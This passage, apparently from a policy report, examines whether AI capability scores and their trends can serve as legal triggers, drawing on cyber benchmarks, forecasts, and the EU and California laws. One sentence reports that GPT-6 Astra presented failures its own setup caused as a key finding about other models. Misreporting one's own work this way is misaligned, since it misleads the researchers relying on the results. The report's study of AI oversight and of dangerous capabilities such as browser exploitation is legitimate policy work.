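A slope can rise for reasons unrelated to automated research. Anthropic itself warns that a threshold based only on the overall pace would respond to more staff, better tools or more computing power. Estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* for three families of models imply that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds as much capability as six to ten months of ordinary progress. One unusually large training run could therefore produce a bend about as big as the one in April.

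The opposite error is more worrying, because a steady slope can hide a large contribution from AI. Suppose a company's index rises by 14 points a year. As easy discoveries run out, human researchers alone would manage only seven, but AI doubles their pace and the index keeps rising by 14. AI is then responsible for half the progress. This weakens Anthropic's argument that a steady pace rules out AI-driven acceleration. In its September card, Anthropic called internal use of AI "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", which lends the example some support.

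A broad index can also miss the ability that matters. Anthropic has an internal model, "Model 2", that it doesn't plan to release. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress, but showed a big jump on a test of substituting for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built the model for a narrow purpose and didn't bother to give it many general skills. A public index would not have included the model, since it is unreleased.

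Outsiders also can't reproduce the AECI. Epoch AI can calculate a public equivalent, and its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch's cybersecurity index. That supports the view that the model was a real jump in one field, but it doesn't show who or what caused the jump. The developer holds the evidence about the cause, and it also chooses the benchmarks and interviews its own staff. Under a law with this trigger, the developer would face new duties if it concluded that AI was responsible.

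Confidential inspection could reduce this conflict of interest. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes non-public evidence that Anthropic shared, including some results of its internal monitoring for acceleration. For Mythos 5.1, METR saw scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed a staff member. One result from METR's own tests was consistent with an above-trend gain in skills relevant to AI research, while the AECI suggested ordinary progress.

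A statute should apply a slope trigger only above a minimum score. Otherwise, the trigger could cover a small company that copied its rivals' methods and went from a score of 120 to 150 in a year. Its slope would be about twice the leaders', though its models would still be behind theirs. The statute would also have to specify whether duties end when the slope falls again, as it apparently did after April.

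### Why Anthropic uses it anyway

Anthropic turned to the slope partly because its other tests had stopped working. It used to give models a set of research tasks, because a model that failed them presumably couldn't automate research. Mythos Preview beat the top human thresholds on all of them, so Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to rule out that ability. The remaining evidence was more subjective. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that those numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents.

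The index at least gives Anthropic a number it can compare across models. The company also argues that the index's trend had been steady enough for a real departure to stand out. It wants its threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extreme, so a measure that sometimes gives a false alarm suits that purpose better than one that triggers too late.

This is a good argument for an early warning, and a legislature could use the slope as one. When the slope passed a set ratio, the developer would have to give inspectors its benchmark results, its records of how staff use AI, and access to the researchers behind the latest gains. A false alarm would then require only some weeks of cooperation from the company. The statute should set in advance the rule for choosing the breakpoint, and require the developer to calculate all the scores from one edition of the index.

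## Testing whether the score predicts the dangers the rule is aimed at

A law that imposes duties at a set AGI Score to prevent cyberattacks assumes that systems above that score are more dangerous than systems below it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume this, because they think dangerous kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. These include "Pandemic AI", "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Recursive AI" (AI that does AI research without people).

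The scoring rules don't settle whether a dangerous capability will appear before or after a system scores 100%. A system could do AI research without being able to hear, so Recursive AI could arrive at a score of 90% or lower. None of the 47 abilities involves laboratory work with viruses, so a system could also reach 100% and be no use to a bioterrorist. A legislature therefore needs evidence that the score rises with the particular danger it wants to address.

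### Three ways to check the link

A regulator looking for that evidence needs a set of models that have both a general score and a result on a direct test of the hazard, such as breaking into a simulated network. The simplest check is the correlation between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI abilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in training. If hacking is one of those abilities, it should also correlate with a general score.

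A high correlation can be misleading, though, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose general scores have ranged over 40 points in recent years, and a model's hazard score typically differs from its general score by four points. If the models are spread evenly over that range, the correlation is about 0.94. But legal disputes concern models near the threshold, and among models within six points of one another, the same relationship gives a correlation of only 0.40.

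The score also has to predict the hazard better than training compute, which most existing rules already use. If compute predicts hacking skill equally well, using the AGI Score adds expense without improving protection.

In a harder check, the regulator uses older models to work out how the score relates to hazard test results, then predicts which of two new models will do better on the hazard test. Guessing would get half of these pairs right. Reynolds recommends repeating this kind of check on systems with a different lineage, which for a regulator means including models from developers whose earlier work wasn't in the data.

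The most useful check on a legal threshold is to count the dangerous systems that score below it. The table uses an invented sample of 40 systems, ten of which prove dangerous in a direct test.

| Threshold | Systems above it | Dangerous systems above it | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 70% | 20 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| 60% | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

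The 60% threshold misses none of the ten dangerous systems here, but ten are too few to show that it is safe. A threshold that missed a quarter of dangerous systems in the long run would still miss none in a sample of ten about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the threshold misses fewer than one in 20, the regulator would need a sample of 59 dangerous systems with no misses.

Nobody can do any of these checks on the AGI Score yet, because only GPT-4 and GPT-5 are known to have one, and two models that differ on both tests always give a perfect correlation, positive or negative. The available evidence comes from other general scores, mainly the ECI.

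### General ability and hacking

Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the Cyber ECI, gives some support to the idea that general ability and hacking skill rise together. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the general index at 169. Both also scored 171 on the Cyber ECI, ahead of the other models that Mantell and Stewart (2026) compared in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests.

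The link was looser in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the hacking trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Anthropic's general index put Mythos Preview five months ahead, though that figure isn't strictly comparable. Someone who watched only that index would have seen that something unusual had happened, but not that it involved hacking.

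General and specific scores can also rank models differently. When Astra first topped the general index, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. On software engineering, it trailed by 164 to 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. These gaps are small compared with the index's usual margins of error, so the reversal could be partly noise. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) saw a similar weakness in Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a separate benchmark. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they ranked it first overall on 206 tasks but called it bad at software engineering.

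GDPx covers 11 fields, including cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, so it is closer to the dangers that worry legislators than the AGI Score's ten domains are. But its total can still hide a strength or weakness in the one field a law is about.

### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch's staff have also tested models on their own jobs, which is useful evidence for a rule about job losses. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results for six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt. The graders marked the work against the standards they apply to colleagues, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the AI.

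Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on the work tasks, although they were three points apart on the general index. In November, Hong (2026) tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two newer models were roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65% on the work tasks. A law that used the index to predict job losses would have treated them as equally likely to replace Epoch's staff.

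The 17 points deserve some caution because they come from only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation. A model could gain that much by going from complete failure to complete success on two of them. The test also gets harder as AI improves, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts.

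A score of 65% also does not mean a model can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the October test if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

There is one comparison of this kind for the AGI Score, though it is old. A reader who commented on Hong and colleagues' article pointed to the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects. GPT-5 automated 1.7% of them, despite its AGI Score of 57%. One model can't establish a correlation, but this result is a reason not to read the score as the share of human work a model can do.

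### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are a good test of whether a general score predicts danger, because they come from different developers than the leading closed models. Anyone can download and run one without the developer's permission. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the release of a dangerous open-weight model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

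Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail by finding how long ago the best closed models had the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this for general ability using an index from Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI did so using the ECI. For cybersecurity, there are estimates from Barry (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), AISI (reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*), and Lyptus Research (reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

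| Source | Ability | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to about May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| The Decoder, on AISI's tests | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research's tests | Cybersecurity | Early 2026 | 5.7 months |

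On these figures, open-weight models are further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. If that is right, an open-weight model will tend to be worse at hacking than a closed model with the same general score, so a single threshold for both will overstate the danger from the open-weight model.

But the difference may not be real, because the estimates use different tests, models and dates. The date alone can matter a good deal. Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model hadn't changed. The fairest comparison is between Epoch's two figures, four months for general ability and six to seven for cybersecurity, and even those come from different parts of the year. Epoch also put the general gap at eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress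 at the leaders' usual rate of about 14 points a year, or about the same as the cybersecurity gap.

A model can also score below the leaders and still be dangerous. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, scored 160 in October, 11 points below the leaders. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested it on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model used each fix to find the flaw it repaired, then built an attack that needed only one click from the victim. It succeeded against six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

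On this evidence, GLM-5.3 doesn't meet the definition of Cyberwarfare AI, since hacking a browser in a controlled test is much easier than running a campaign against a power grid. But a rule that covered only models within ten points of the leaders on the Cyber ECI would have excluded GLM-5.3, and it would exempt increasingly dangerous models each year as the leaders improved. A fixed threshold makes more sense, unless defenders improve as fast as the leading models.

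### Dangers that nobody has written a test for

If general scores are an uncertain guide, a legislature could ignore them and require a direct test for each danger. Breaking into a realistic network is much closer to the harm the rule is meant to prevent than doing well in mathematics and reading. The developer also learns from the result what to fix.

Direct tests also have gaps. The benchmarks in the Cyber ECI mostly measure how well a model exploits known flaws, which is a separate skill from finding new ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding new flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at real software instead. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview.

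That may be weaker evidence of a more dangerous model than it looks, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of them with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

A direct test can also underestimate a model. Several benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, which helped to hide a large gap in their ability to build attacks. Results also depend on how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) the model can use during the test. Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by how long a person would need to do the tasks a model could complete. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder. *AI R&D-relevant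 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI research abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

The best argument for a general score is that it could help inspectors find dangers that nobody has thought to test for directly. A system that suddenly improves at many unrelated tasks may also have improved at something harmful, so a large rise in its general score would give inspectors a reason to investigate.

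It is hard to know how much to trust that warning, because nobody can count how often a score misses a danger that nobody has defined. General scores also sometimes fail to flag dangers that people do test for. Anthropic's index, for example, did not flag the research skills of the company's unreleased "Model 2". A high general score is therefore a good reason to investigate a system, but a system with a low score may still be dangerous.

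### Using the score to decide who gets tested

A legislature could combine the two approaches by using a general score to decide which systems must take the direct tests. In Reynolds's terms, the score would still feed into a decision, but the direct tests would supply the evidence of danger. A false positive would then mean only some extra testing for a developer, so the threshold could be low. In the invented sample above, a threshold of 60% would send 30 of the 40 systems for testing, including all ten dangerous ones.

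A screen like this is worthwhile only if scoring a system is much cheaper than testing it for hazards. Suppose it costs $200,000 to calculate a system's AGI Score and $300,000 to test it for hazards. Testing all 40 systems directly would cost $12 million, while scoring all 40 and then testing 30 would cost $17 million. Because the screen excludes only a quarter of the systems, it saves money only if scoring costs less than $75,000 per system, a quarter of the cost of hazard testing.

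The AGI Score will probably be hard to fit to that condition, since graders have to assess 47 abilities and wait for a model to go through 48 hours' worth of experience. The ECI takes less work because it reuses results that often exist already. Training compute takes even less work to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

Any general screen needs exceptions. Specialised models can get low general scores, so a model trained mainly for biology or hacking should take the relevant tests whatever its total. A powerful open-weight model should too, before its release, because the tests are of little use once anyone can download it. A developer also shouldn't be able to avoid testing by switching off memory or audio to lower a model's score, since a model needs neither to write an attack on a browser.

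The regulator should also test a random sample of the systems that score below the threshold. If it tests only those above 60%, it will never find a dangerous system below 60%, and its records will show no missed systems. Suppose 200 systems fall below the line and ten of them are dangerous. A random sample of 40 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. If it did, the regulator could find out why that system scored low and either lower the threshold or add another exception.

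## Turning a score into an expected date

A legislature that picks a threshold will also want to know when a model is likely to reach it. Suppose a law imposes duties at an AGI Score of 95%, and the regulator needs two years to hire graders, write a protocol and rehearse it. That work should start by August 2026 if a model will reach 95% in August 2028, but it can wait until August 2028 if the model will get there in August 2030. Many statutes also require a review by a set date, and a review is of little use if it comes after the event it was meant to prepare for.

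A percentage makes the date of AGI look easy to work out. GPT-5 seems to be 57% of the way there, and the increase from GPT-4's score seems to give the rate of progress.

### Three dates from two scores

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 28.8 months apart. The score rose by 30 points in that time, or about 12.5 points a year. At that pace, it would take another 36.5 months to gain the 38 points needed to reach 95%, which gives a date of August 2028.

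The line can't continue for long after that, because it would pass 100% in January 2029. Forecasters often use a logistic curve for a quantity with a maximum. The curve is S-shaped, rising fastest at 50% and flattening near the top. To fit one, a forecaster converts each score s (as a fraction) into log-odds, which rise steadily over time if the curve is right:

Log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

1. GPT-4's 27% becomes −0.99 and GPT-5's 57% becomes 0.28, a rise of 1.28 in 28.8 months.
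2. A score of 95% becomes 2.94, which is another 2.66 above GPT-5.
3. At the same pace, that takes 2.66 ÷ 1.28 × 28.8, or about 60 months, which gives August 2030.

The third date uses Fourati's coherence scores, which penalise an uneven profile. They rose by 17 points, from 7% to 24%. If they keep rising at the same rate, they will gain the remaining 71 points in about 120 months and reach 95% in August 2035.

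| Threshold | AGI Score, straight line | AGI Score, logistic curve | Fourati's score, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | June 2027 | September 2027 | July 2033 |
| 95% | August 2028 | August 2030 | August 2035 |
| 100% | January 2029 | Never | May 2036 |

Two scores aren't enough to tell which curve is right, because both curves pass through both scores. A third score in December 2026 would help little. The straight line predicts a best score of about 74% for that month and the logistic curve about 73%, so ordinary grading error would hide the difference. The predictions won't be eight points apart until August 2028, when the straight line reaches 95%.

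The choice of curve matters much less for a lower threshold. The two curves for the AGI Score reach 80% only three months apart, but the logistic curve takes three years to go from 95% to 99%. A threshold below the last few points of the scale therefore gives a drafter a more predictable date.

Grading error also affects the expected date. The straight line would reach 95% in February 2028 if GPT-5's true score were three points higher, and in March 2029 if it were three points lower.

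### Where the missing points are

All of these calculations assume that the next 38 points will come the way the last 30 did, but 12 of those 30 came from handling images and audio, a one-time gain. If the score kept rising at the pace of the other 18 points, it would reach 95% in about September 2030.

GPT-5 also scored no higher than GPT-4 in long-term memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. Those three domains account for 23 of the 43 points it still lacks. Without improvement there, its total score could not exceed 77%, even with full marks in every other domain.

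Khoja and Hiscott look at each domain where models lose many points and ask which of three kinds of advance would close the gap, rather than extrapolating the total score. "Business-as-usual" advances come from ordinary research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is about as large as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as pretrained Transformers (the design behind today's language models) did.

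| Domain | Points GPT-5 lacks | Points gained since GPT-4 | What Khoja and Hiscott think it will take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0 | A standard breakthrough |
| Speed | 7 | 0 | Ordinary engineering |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | 0 | Ordinary engineering |
| Visual processing | 6 | 4 | Ordinary engineering |
| Working memory | 6 | 2 | Ordinary engineering |
| Auditory processing | 4 | 6 | Ordinary engineering |
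| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | 7 | Ordinary engineering |
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | Not discussed |

Their reasons vary in strength. For hearing, they note that the start-up Sesame AI had much better voice models than the largest companies, which suggests the large companies had other priorities. For working memory, they expect models to match people on images and sound, as they already do on text. For long-term memory, they rely partly on the attention company leaders were giving it, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought existing ideas might be nearly enough.

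Khoja then gave a personal forecast in October 2025 of a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, Khoja reported more confidence in the same probabilities after seeing newer models. The note gives the target as "at least 95" instead of "above 95". This is a one-point difference, and a statute would have to specify which threshold applies.

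Khoja's dates are close to those from the straight line and the logistic curve, but the reasoning is different. To get above 95%, a model needs at least six of the ten points for long-term memory storage, even with full marks everywhere else, so the forecast depends largely on one breakthrough. A threshold of 80% doesn't require that breakthrough, so Khoja's dates are of little use for predicting when a model will reach it.

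Khoja doesn't give a probability for each domain, so readers can't recalculate the forecast when one changes. This matters because a model above 95% can lack at most four points, so nearly all seven large gaps have to close. If each gap had an independent 90% chance of closing by the end of 2028, the chance of all seven closing would be 48%.

Khoja's forecast is also limited to publicly released models. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra to produce its September 2026 proof on the Navier–Stokes equations. A regulator that wants to oversee companies' internal models would probably need its graders sooner than Khoja's dates suggest.

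### How the judgements look a year later

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports Khoja and Hiscott on vision. They had already seen fast progress on MindCube, a test of keeping track of a space from different viewpoints, where GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a running log by the AI consultant Alan Thompson (2026), includes newer results from a test in which Epoch AI's staff assembled three pieces of IKEA furniture with deliberate mistakes and asked models to find the mistakes in photographs. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% ten months later, with no sign that this took a breakthrough.

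Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scored 87% on a test of embodied reasoning, or working out how to act on physical objects. A model has to pass this and four other subjects to earn the AGI Score's two points for visual reasoning, so this result may not have changed the total.

The evidence on hallucination is more mixed. Artificial Analysis tests factual recall with 6,000 questions, according to VentureBeat. In October 2026, Argon gave a wrong answer to 15% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and declined to answer the rest. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 51%. The AGI Score counts wrong answers as a share of all questions. Argon answered half the questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 7.5% of the total, while Astra was wrong on about 19%.

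The AGI Score requires a result below 5% on a different set of questions, so these figures can't show whether either model would pass. They do suggest that Khoja and Hiscott were right to call the problem tractable. But Argon's makers accepted lower accuracy to get more honest refusals, and Astra's makers apparently did not. The date when a model earns these four points may therefore depend as much on what a company wants to sell as on its engineers' ability.

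Researchers have made progress on long-term memory, but it is unclear whether any released model would earn points for it. In October 2026, Google Research described a system that keeps new information in short-term memory during a "wake" phase and moves it into its permanent parameters during a "sleep" phase. The system learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and retained both, while other methods lost the first language after learning the second.

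This looks like the kind of advance Khoja and Hiscott expected, and it makes their choice of "breakthrough" over "paradigm shift" more plausible. But it is still a research result, and a company would have to build it into a product that serves millions of people before a released model could earn the points.

### Hardest last, or all at once

The remaining points could take the longest to gain. Developers tend to solve the easier problems first, and all-or-nothing pass marks may hide their progress on the harder ones. Some of the points may also have little commercial value, such as the one point for musical judgement, which companies have no obvious reason to pursue quickly.

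But many of the missing points could arrive together. If Khoja and Hiscott are right that weak perception explains most failures on visual tasks, better perception could add about ten points across three domains: five in visual processing, three in working memory and two in reasoning. A working long-term memory could add up to ten more. Together, these two advances could raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 77%, perhaps in a single release. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose this abruptly, from under 1% to 62.7% within six months.

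A regulator following the straight line would expect the score to take about 19 months to rise from 57% to 77%. If a single release added all 20 points, the regulator would have no warning.

A sudden gain can move two forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose a new model had appeared in August 2026 that differed from GPT-5 only in earning three points for memory. Its AGI Score would be 60%, and a straight line from GPT-4 through that score would reach 95% in March 2030, 19 months later than before. Its coherence score would be about 54%, and a line drawn the same way would reach 95% in about July 2029, six years earlier than before.

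### Thompson's countdown

Thompson publishes a different percentage, which stood at 99% in November 2026. It measures progress towards a machine that performs like an average person and can act in the physical world through a robot body. Thompson reads about each new result and decides whether to raise the percentage, without using a formula.

| Date | Countdown | Event that Thompson cites |
|---|---|---|
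| August 2017 | 20% | Google's Transformer |
| November 2020 | 30% | GPT-3 |
| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | 61% | Google's Gemini Ultra |
| April 2025 | 94% | A household robot from 1X |
| November 2025 | 96% | A Google design for continual learning |
| September 2026 | 99% | A Figure robot that tidied 30 unfamiliar homes |

The countdown is a rare test of extrapolation because, in 2023, readers used its early values to predict when it would reach 100%. They produced four dates, two with GPT-4's help: January 2025, July 2025, July 2026 and October 2026. All four have passed. The countdown rose 46 points in the 25 months after GPT-4, then only five in the next 17 months. A fitted curve could not have predicted that slowdown, because the slowdown depended on how Thompson would judge robots that didn't yet exist.

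The percentages also don't match their own milestones very well. Thompson associates about 50% with truthfulness and about 80% with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. The countdown passed 50% in 2023 and 80% by March 2025, yet Thompson's table of average human abilities marks both milestones as unmet in 2025 and met in 2026.

Thompson's last 1% is for assembling something like IKEA furniture, which needs many steps of fine handwork. That point could take longer than the previous five, or one demonstration could complete the score next week.

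Thompson rejects the AGI Score because it demands more than an average person can do and leaves out physical abilities. The same model could meet Thompson's human standard on hallucination but fail the AGI Score's. Thompson decided that Argon had met the human standard for truthfulness, partly by comparing it with studies of how often people lie, though lying is different from making an honest mistake. Under the AGI Score, Argon would still have to get its hallucination rate below 5%.

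The countdown is useful as a dated log of results, particularly in robotics, but using it as a legal trigger would let one person start or delay a company's duties.

### Forecasts of other milestones

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast that doesn't use a percentage of AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

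| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Khoja | A company publicly releases a model with an AGI Score above 95% | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The first two rows can both be right, because AI could take over a company's research while scoring well below 95%. The third row is harder to reconcile with Khoja's forecast. A system that beats top experts at virtually everything would probably also score above 95%, so Lifland and colleagues seem to expect that score about a year earlier than Khoja did. Part of the difference may be that Khoja's forecast requires the model to be public.

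Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. From this estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

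They then tried several methods of turning the 1.7 estimate into a date. A full model of AI research, restricted to scenarios that matched the estimate, gave a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Even with more data, the AGI Score would produce the same spread of dates, because much of the disagreement comes from the choice of method.

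In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described two weaknesses of extrapolating METR's time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding. Nobody knew what time horizon would be enough, and people disagreed about the shape of the curve. Using the AGI Score avoids the first problem if the law names the threshold, but the shape of the curve is still open to dispute.

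A forecast can also change because the forecaster revises what AI must be able to do to reach the milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. One reason was faster progress, and another was that Kokotajlo now thought AI would need to handle tasks that take people one year, rather than three.

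Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

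*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. So a legislature shouldn't treat the earliest forecast date as settled.

A regulator can still prepare for an early date, because preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. Hiring graders two years too soon wastes some salaries, but if they are hired two years too late, nobody can tell whether the law applies. A sensible review clause would schedule the first review for the first half of 2027 and require another as soon as any model reached 75% or earned points for long-term memory storage. For a threshold above 95%, the memory points are the better warning, because no model can reach that threshold without them.

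## Attaching duties: one cut-off or graduated bands

A legislature can attach duties to a score in at least five ways. The table applies an example of each to a model with an AGI Score of 78%.

| Legal form | Example | Result at 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Bright line | All duties begin at 80% | No duties |
| Rebuttable presumption | All duties begin at 80%, unless the developer shows that the model isn't dangerous | No duties, unless the regulator can also add models below the line |
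| Graduated bands | Light duties begin at 60%, heavier ones at 75% and the heaviest at 90% | The middle set of duties |
| Line with a margin for error | All duties begin at 80%, but any score within five points of the line requires a second grading | A second grading |
| Trigger for a review | Safety tests begin at 70%, and the duties depend on their results | Safety tests |

Laws already in force use some of these forms, though they measure training compute instead of a general score.

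### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model poses such risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which *Recital 111* explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

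The threshold mainly determines who has to prove what. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will. The company can argue at the same time that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, benchmark results and the number of users.

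An AGI Score could therefore be used in a European case without any change to the Act. The Commission could cite a high score as evidence for designating a model. The Commission's guidelines let a company contest the presumption with evidence about its model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), so a company could cite a low score in its defence. This might well be the first way an AGI Score is used in a legal case.

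### California's two tiers

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore above the EU threshold but below California's.

According to AGORA's text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any developer above the threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

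These duties are graduated, but the second step depends on the company's revenue, not on what its model can do. A company with revenue of $400 million has the lighter duties even if its model is as dangerous as a richer rival's. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. In the meantime, an accountant can check the revenue test, and it spares small companies paperwork they can't easily afford.

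SB 53 also blocks some obvious ways to avoid its duties. It counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary. It also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California still has not settled which companies to cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

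By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because the developer holds the records. The AGI Score can't be measured before a model exists, and testing 47 abilities is not simple, but anyone with enough access to the model can repeat most of the tests.

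### Capability scores written for European law

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts how to measure capability directly. Their studies give their own views, not the Commission's.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, address the Act's lower tier, which covers all general-purpose models. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they draw on CHC theory, but reduce it to four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model's score in each domain is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. They average the scores and test different thresholds on 15 models.

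| Threshold | Models that qualify as general-purpose |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 1 |

At these thresholds the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means give identical results, because none of the 15 models has the kind of zero that sharply lowers GPT-5's geometric mean. Where the threshold is set matters far more. Burden and colleagues think that 4.0 matches most people's idea of a general-purpose model, citing GPT-4o as an example. But in their results GPT-4o averages 3.90 and falls short, while a small DeepSeek model averages 4.13 and passes. They also consider a rule that would cover a model if it passes in three of the four domains, so that one weak domain doesn't exempt it.

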